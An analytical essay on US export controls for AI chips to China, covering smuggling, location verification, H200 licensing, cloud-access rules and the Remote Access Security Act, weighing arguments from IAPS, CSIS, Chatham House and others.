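If the later figures are even roughly right, the 2023 study correctly predicted that smuggling would grow but greatly underestimated the increase. Smuggled chips would also have been a substantial part of China's supply. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they provided 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

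### Checking where a chip is

Smugglers can fool inspectors. The Supermicro defendants allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits, according to a BISI briefing on the case, *AI Chip Smuggling*. Grunewald and Fist therefore want chip designers to add location verification, which they believe Nvidia could deliver through a software update.

A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can produce, because it holds a secret key. The server measures how long this takes. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hainan, in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the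 Chinese mainland. The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km, since signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower and network equipment adds delays.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that smugglers could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. But a delay can only make a chip look farther away, and a chip in Shenzhen cannot respond to a server in Singapore fast enough to pass, whatever route the signal takes. Stealing the chip's key would be a more serious attack, because another machine near the server could then respond in the chip's place.

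The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so even a server in the same city would need a response in under a millisecond to rule China out. CSIS also points out that some data centres have no internet connection and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that does not respond may be switched off, so Grunewald and Fist treat a missing response as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

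In 2025, IAPS researchers presented location verification as a way to reduce or even replace in-person inspections. IAPS's 2026 guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), is more cautious. It covers several methods that could be in use within about a year, including timing a chip's replies to estimate its location. Exporters or auditors could use these timed replies as a first check, and follow up with a video tour or a visit if something looks wrong. The guide acknowledges that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, and that smugglers could fake a video with AI. It adds checks on who owns the buyer and whether its business fits the declared use, which could catch a shell company before the chips are shipped. The guide also relies more on exporters and private auditors, because BIS lacks the staff to do the checks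 itself. The 2026 plan is more convincing because a smuggler would have to defeat several different checks.

### Rewards for informants and money for BIS

Smuggling on this scale involves brokers, sales staff and shippers, any of whom might inform on the others for enough money. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would pay people who report export violations out of the resulting fines. An IAPS brief suggests ways to strengthen the bill. Grunewald and Fist recommend rewards of 10% to 30% of the penalty, open to foreigners, as in a US securities regulator's programme that has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion. They also want private citizens to be able to sue violators on the government's behalf. However, many smugglers work abroad, where the United States may struggle to collect the fines that would fund the rewards.

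BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases. Grunewald and Fist backed the White House's request to raise the agency's total budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. The administration has since asked for $450 million for 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald still consider too little to close the gap. More money would not help much inside China, because Chinese law limits BIS investigations there. Those limits also make the conditions on licensed H200 sales hard to enforce.

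### Cost, privacy and foreign trust

Cost is a weak objection to location verification. CSIS, which is critical of the idea, estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. By comparison, Nvidia earned about $30 billion in its 2024 financial year.

Grunewald and Fist respond to privacy concerns by saying that the method reveals only a chip's rough location, and only when the owner chooses to prove it. But they also suggest making regular proof a condition of importing chips, which would make that choice less free.

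Foreign buyers' trust is harder to secure. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS fears that tracking features would push other customers towards suppliers in Europe or Israel, and compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US plan to give the government access to encrypted messages. The comparison exaggerates the intrusion, since a timed reply exposes none of the customer's data. Still, buyers would have to trust an American company's assurance that the software does nothing else. CSIS prefers voluntary checks and a technical review by the US standards agency, and it agrees with IAPS that BIS needs more staff and better tools.

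Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that chip controls alone will largely fail, because demand makes smuggling too profitable to stop, developers are getting more out of each chip, and countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from building the best model. It cites DeepSeek as a company that adapted to the controls. But Grunewald and Fist had already pointed out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023 and only 10% to 30% less capable than unrestricted chips. Its founder also said the company's problem was chip bans, not money. So DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence of how well the later, tighter rules work.

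Chatham House and IAPS are closer than they seem. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power, and like IAPS it wants further controls on cloud access. It also wants controls on the use of advanced models. The two differ mainly on smuggling. Chatham House sees it as a reason to rely less on chip controls, while Grunewald, in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, sees it as a reason to enforce them better. Grunewald has the better argument for now, because the United States has barely tried the cheaper measures, such as random inspections and timed replies.

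### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these measures. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, originally gave companies 180 days to add location verification to advanced AI chips. In March 2026, a House committee passed a looser version, which allows the Commerce Department a year and lets it choose between methods, including "periodic" audits (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that smugglers can prepare for an inspection they expect. Fist and Grunewald's plan for random, short-notice inspections would avoid this problem.

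On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip bill has a good chance of becoming law, but it was not yet law in early December.

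The chip industry's trade group, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. Because it is a tool for customers, it would do little to expose a customer who smuggles chips, unless Nvidia or BIS made its use a condition of sale.

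## Licensed sales and rented computing: IAPS on China's legal access to US chips

Chinese companies can legally use American chips by buying models that BIS has licensed for sale to China, or by renting chips in data centres outside the country. IAPS covered both routes in 2026, in memos, briefs and reports rather than formal comments.

### The H200 policy of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue, as Wang and Delach recount in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*. BIS turned this decision into a rule on 13 January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rule moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The IAPS memo *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* notes that the presumption of denial still applies to other embargoed countries, such as Russia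 and Iran.

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which often limits how fast a large model can run. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processor, so its TPP is also about 15,800. Its bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, exceeds both limits. IAPS expected BIS to approve only the H200 and AMD's MI325X, because the administration's tariff announcement covered only those two.

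The rule's text in the Federal Register and the IAPS memo set out the main conditions:

- Shipments of a chip model to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US orders or divert manufacturing capacity from US customers.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of proposed remote users in countries of concern.
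- A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

The last condition also makes the 25% fee possible. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, where the government can charge a tariff on them. IAPS doubts this arrangement would survive in court but notes that Nvidia and AMD benefit from it and are unlikely to sue.

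IAPS calls some of the conditions sound but considers nearly all of them unenforceable. BIS cannot see the order books of chip factories, so it would have to take the exporter's word on manufacturing capacity. Once the chips are in China, BIS would depend on Chinese companies to keep the military and intelligence services from using them. An H200 has no "kill-switch", and IAPS argues that a buyer who has already received hundreds of thousands of chips has little to fear from losing the next order. BIS could keep some leverage by licensing the chips in small batches, because a buyer that broke the conditions could lose its next delivery.

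CNAS (2026) similarly wrote that even with location verification, it is "virtually impossible" to stop prohibited users from reaching the chips through the cloud.

### How well the numbers hold up

Based on CNAS's analysis, IAPS estimated that the 50% rule would initially allow sales of 900,000 chips. It expected the limit to grow by 150,000 per quarter at first and then level off as American customers moved to newer models. Other estimates of the limit are similar. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a later IAPS brief, gives about 890,000, and *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives up to one million.

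The memo's description of BIS as giving China "millions" of chips is less careful. If the limit rose by 150,000 chips per quarter, it would take almost two years to reach two million, and IAPS itself expected growth to slow.

IAPS also equates 900,000 chips with about two years of Chinese production. It cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 227,400 to 606,400 comparable chips a year, which would make 900,000 chips about 1.5 to 4 years' worth. Two years matches roughly the middle of the production estimate, but IAPS doesn't mention the uncertainty in the memo. IAPS also claims that the sales would double China's access to AI computing power. Figures in its later brief on cloud computing imply that China had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, in which case 900,000 H200s would add about 80%.

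IAPS estimates that the fee would raise at most $6.75 billion, which implies a price of $30,000 and a fee of $7,500 per chip. That maximum applies only to the initial limit, and each further 150,000 chips would bring in about $1.1 billion more. Even so, IAPS is right that the revenue is trivial for a government that collected $5.23 trillion in taxes in 2025, and it is a poor reason to make the sales.

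### The case for selling

The government had better reasons than the fee for allowing the sales. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Huawei's progress influenced officials. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system was said to match Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. The argument is that if China can build comparable systems anyway, it is better to keep its developers dependent on Nvidia's software. The article also describes the sales as an attempt to slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Nvidia makes a similar argument about access to American computing in general.

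But Huawei's system links 384 chips and Nvidia's links 72. Matching one Nvidia system does not mean that Huawei can make enough of its own, and IAPS's production figures suggest that quantity is China's main problem. The argument about dependence also assumes that Beijing will let companies stay dependent. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) describes China's response to the H200 offer as lukewarm. Beijing has pushed technology companies towards domestic chips and was reportedly considering import restrictions of its own.

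IAPS's later brief expected China to buy hundreds of thousands of H200s and noted that Nvidia was going ahead with production for Chinese customers. But 900,000 is the legal ceiling, and actual deliveries depend on BIS licences and Beijing's permission. If Beijing keeps purchases low, the policy will do less harm than IAPS feared and also create less of the dependence the US government wanted.

CSIS's *Export Controls* rejects the premise that H200 exports necessarily come at American buyers' expense and argues that the government should not direct a private company's commercial decisions. IAPS argues more narrowly that BIS has required a promise about supply that it cannot check. IAPS concedes that American companies could give BIS some evidence by complaining about delayed orders.

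### Why renting escaped the rules

BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network is not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia or even in the United States.

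Many Chinese companies rented access to US chips abroad. Tan describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill to close this gap, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. The main text gives the increase as "at least 60 percent", but the endnote makes the figure conditional on the reports being right. The INF Tech and Tencent deals account for about 39,000 of the 670,000 H100-equivalents, or 6%. There is a strong case that China rents computing on a large scale, but the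 60% figure is a rough estimate.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Act would amend the export control law to let BIS regulate remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. A 2024 version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The new Senate bill was still in committee when IAPS wrote its brief.

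The House and Senate texts cover different cloud services. The Senate bill covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents machines and installs its own software. IAPS wants to add "platform as a service", in which the provider manages the machines and supplies the tools, and the customer brings its code and data. A company can train a powerful model either way, so customers could avoid a law that covered only raw machines by switching to a managed platform. This argument is convincing. Nvidia avoided a chip control in a similar way in 2022, by changing one specification.

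The House text also appears to cover "software as a service", meaning finished programs such as chatbots. This could give BIS power over who may use American AI models. IAPS illustrates the problem with a letter in which the Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or transfer them to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users. It defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States "in any manner", which left unclear whether answering a foreigner's question over the internet counted. Anthropic shut off access to the models, so IAPS infers that the company thought answering such questions did count as an export.

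IAPS argues that a carefully written law covering software could limit a power that the government is already trying to use through less suitable rules. But its proposed wording for platforms is loose. It includes managed services that let a customer "operate" an AI model, which could be read to cover services that run someone else's model on the customer's behalf. Congress would need to define "operate" if it wanted to regulate computing power without also regulating chatbots.

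### IAPS's proposals for a cloud rule

IAPS wanted BIS to act without waiting for Congress. Its report *Cloud Compute: A Policy Escalation Framework* recommends that BIS publish a rule on cloud computing and proposes a framework for escalating the policy. *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* calls for the government to prohibit remote access to controlled chips. It also calls for mechanisms to prevent smuggling, limits on H200 licences, and cooperation with allies on chipmaking equipment.

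The framework almost certainly came before the November rule, because it calls for BIS to issue one. It is less clear whether *How to Secure Advanced U.S. Chips* came before or after the rule. IAPS lists its publications newest first and puts this paper above the framework, and both were out by 22 November 2026. Its demand for a complete ban would have made sense at either time, because the rule stops well short of one.

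### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced the interim final rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November. Its text uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as a recent executive order requires. BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to a subsidiary of such a company. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the data centres themselves as being in embargoed countries.

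Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked to work as a unit. That equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be about 45 times the threshold. A customer could try to stay below it by renting from 45 unconnected sites, but training one large model across them would be very slow. Running a finished model is much easier to split between sites, so the rule is probably better at preventing training than everyday use.

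The rule covers rented computing without the new Act because it regulates the chip rather than the rental. BIS already controls chips after they are exported, and a change in how a foreign owner uses them can count as a new transfer. The operator of a data centre in Thailand therefore needs a licence to start serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. Centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees.

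This approach leaves a gap because, as Tan points out, selling a chip to an American company for use in the United States is not an export. Chinese customers can therefore apparently still rent computing power from data centres there. The best remaining argument for the Remote Access Security Act is that it would close that route.

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. IAPS's 2023 study had listed the four Asian countries as likely smuggling routes, but BIS does not credit IAPS in the rule.

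| Issue | IAPS's position | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Prohibit remote access to controlled chips | Licence needed above 12 million TPP, with case-by-case review |
| Type of service | Raw machines and managed platforms | Direct or indirect access to computing power, except for recommender systems |
| Legal basis | New authority from Congress, and a BIS rule | Existing power over chip exports |
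| Smuggling | New mechanisms to prevent it | Licences for five more countries and stricter customer checks |
| H200 sales | Limit licences | Not among the changes BIS lists |
| Access to AI models | Clear limits on any new power | Repeals the control on model weights |

BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the new rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. These accounts suggest that the rule had causes other than think-tank advice.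 IAPS's publication list contained no response to the rule on 22 November, but IAPS has until 19 January 2027 to file a comment.

### What the cloud controls could cost

Retaliation by China is the most serious risk Tan raises. When the United States extended export controls to subsidiaries of Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted rare earth exports. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry needs. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule became public, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

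Tan also warns that the United States can use cloud controls as a threat only until it imposes them. An escalating policy like the one IAPS proposed would weaken this objection, because each step would leave a stricter one in reserve. Case-by-case licensing also weakens it, since BIS can approve or refuse applications as relations with China change.

Tan fears that Southeast Asian data centres will turn to Chinese chips to avoid the cost of checking their customers. This is a smaller problem for now, because Chinese suppliers have few chips to spare. The exemption for American companies in the five listed countries may cause more resentment, because it gives those companies an advantage over local competitors.

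Renting also has security benefits that selling lacks. American agencies may be able to learn what Chinese developers are doing on US-owned clouds, and an operator can cut off a rented chip at any time. IAPS's reasoning about the missing kill switch implies that a chip rented in Malaysia is less dangerous than an H200 sold to Beijing. Yet BIS now reviews both case by case, and the H200 policy allows sales in far larger quantities than the 760 H100s that trigger the cloud rule. IAPS is more consistent because it wants to restrict both. The cloud rule should be easier to enforce than the H200 conditions, because a Malaysian operator that breaks it risks losing access to the next generation of Nvidia chips.

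### Chipmaking equipment

These restrictions matter less if China can make enough good chips itself. IAPS therefore also supports controls on chipmaking machines, and argues that these have significantly delayed China's AI chip production and underpin the American lead in computing. The case is strong in principle because so few companies make the most advanced machines, and each machine kept out of China prevents years of production. The controls depend on allies, above all the Netherlands, where ASML is based, so IAPS wants Washington to tighten them together with those allies. The size of the delay is harder to establish, because China was already behind before the controls and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite them. Estimates of Chinese chip output vary so widely that even the current effect of the controls is uncertain.
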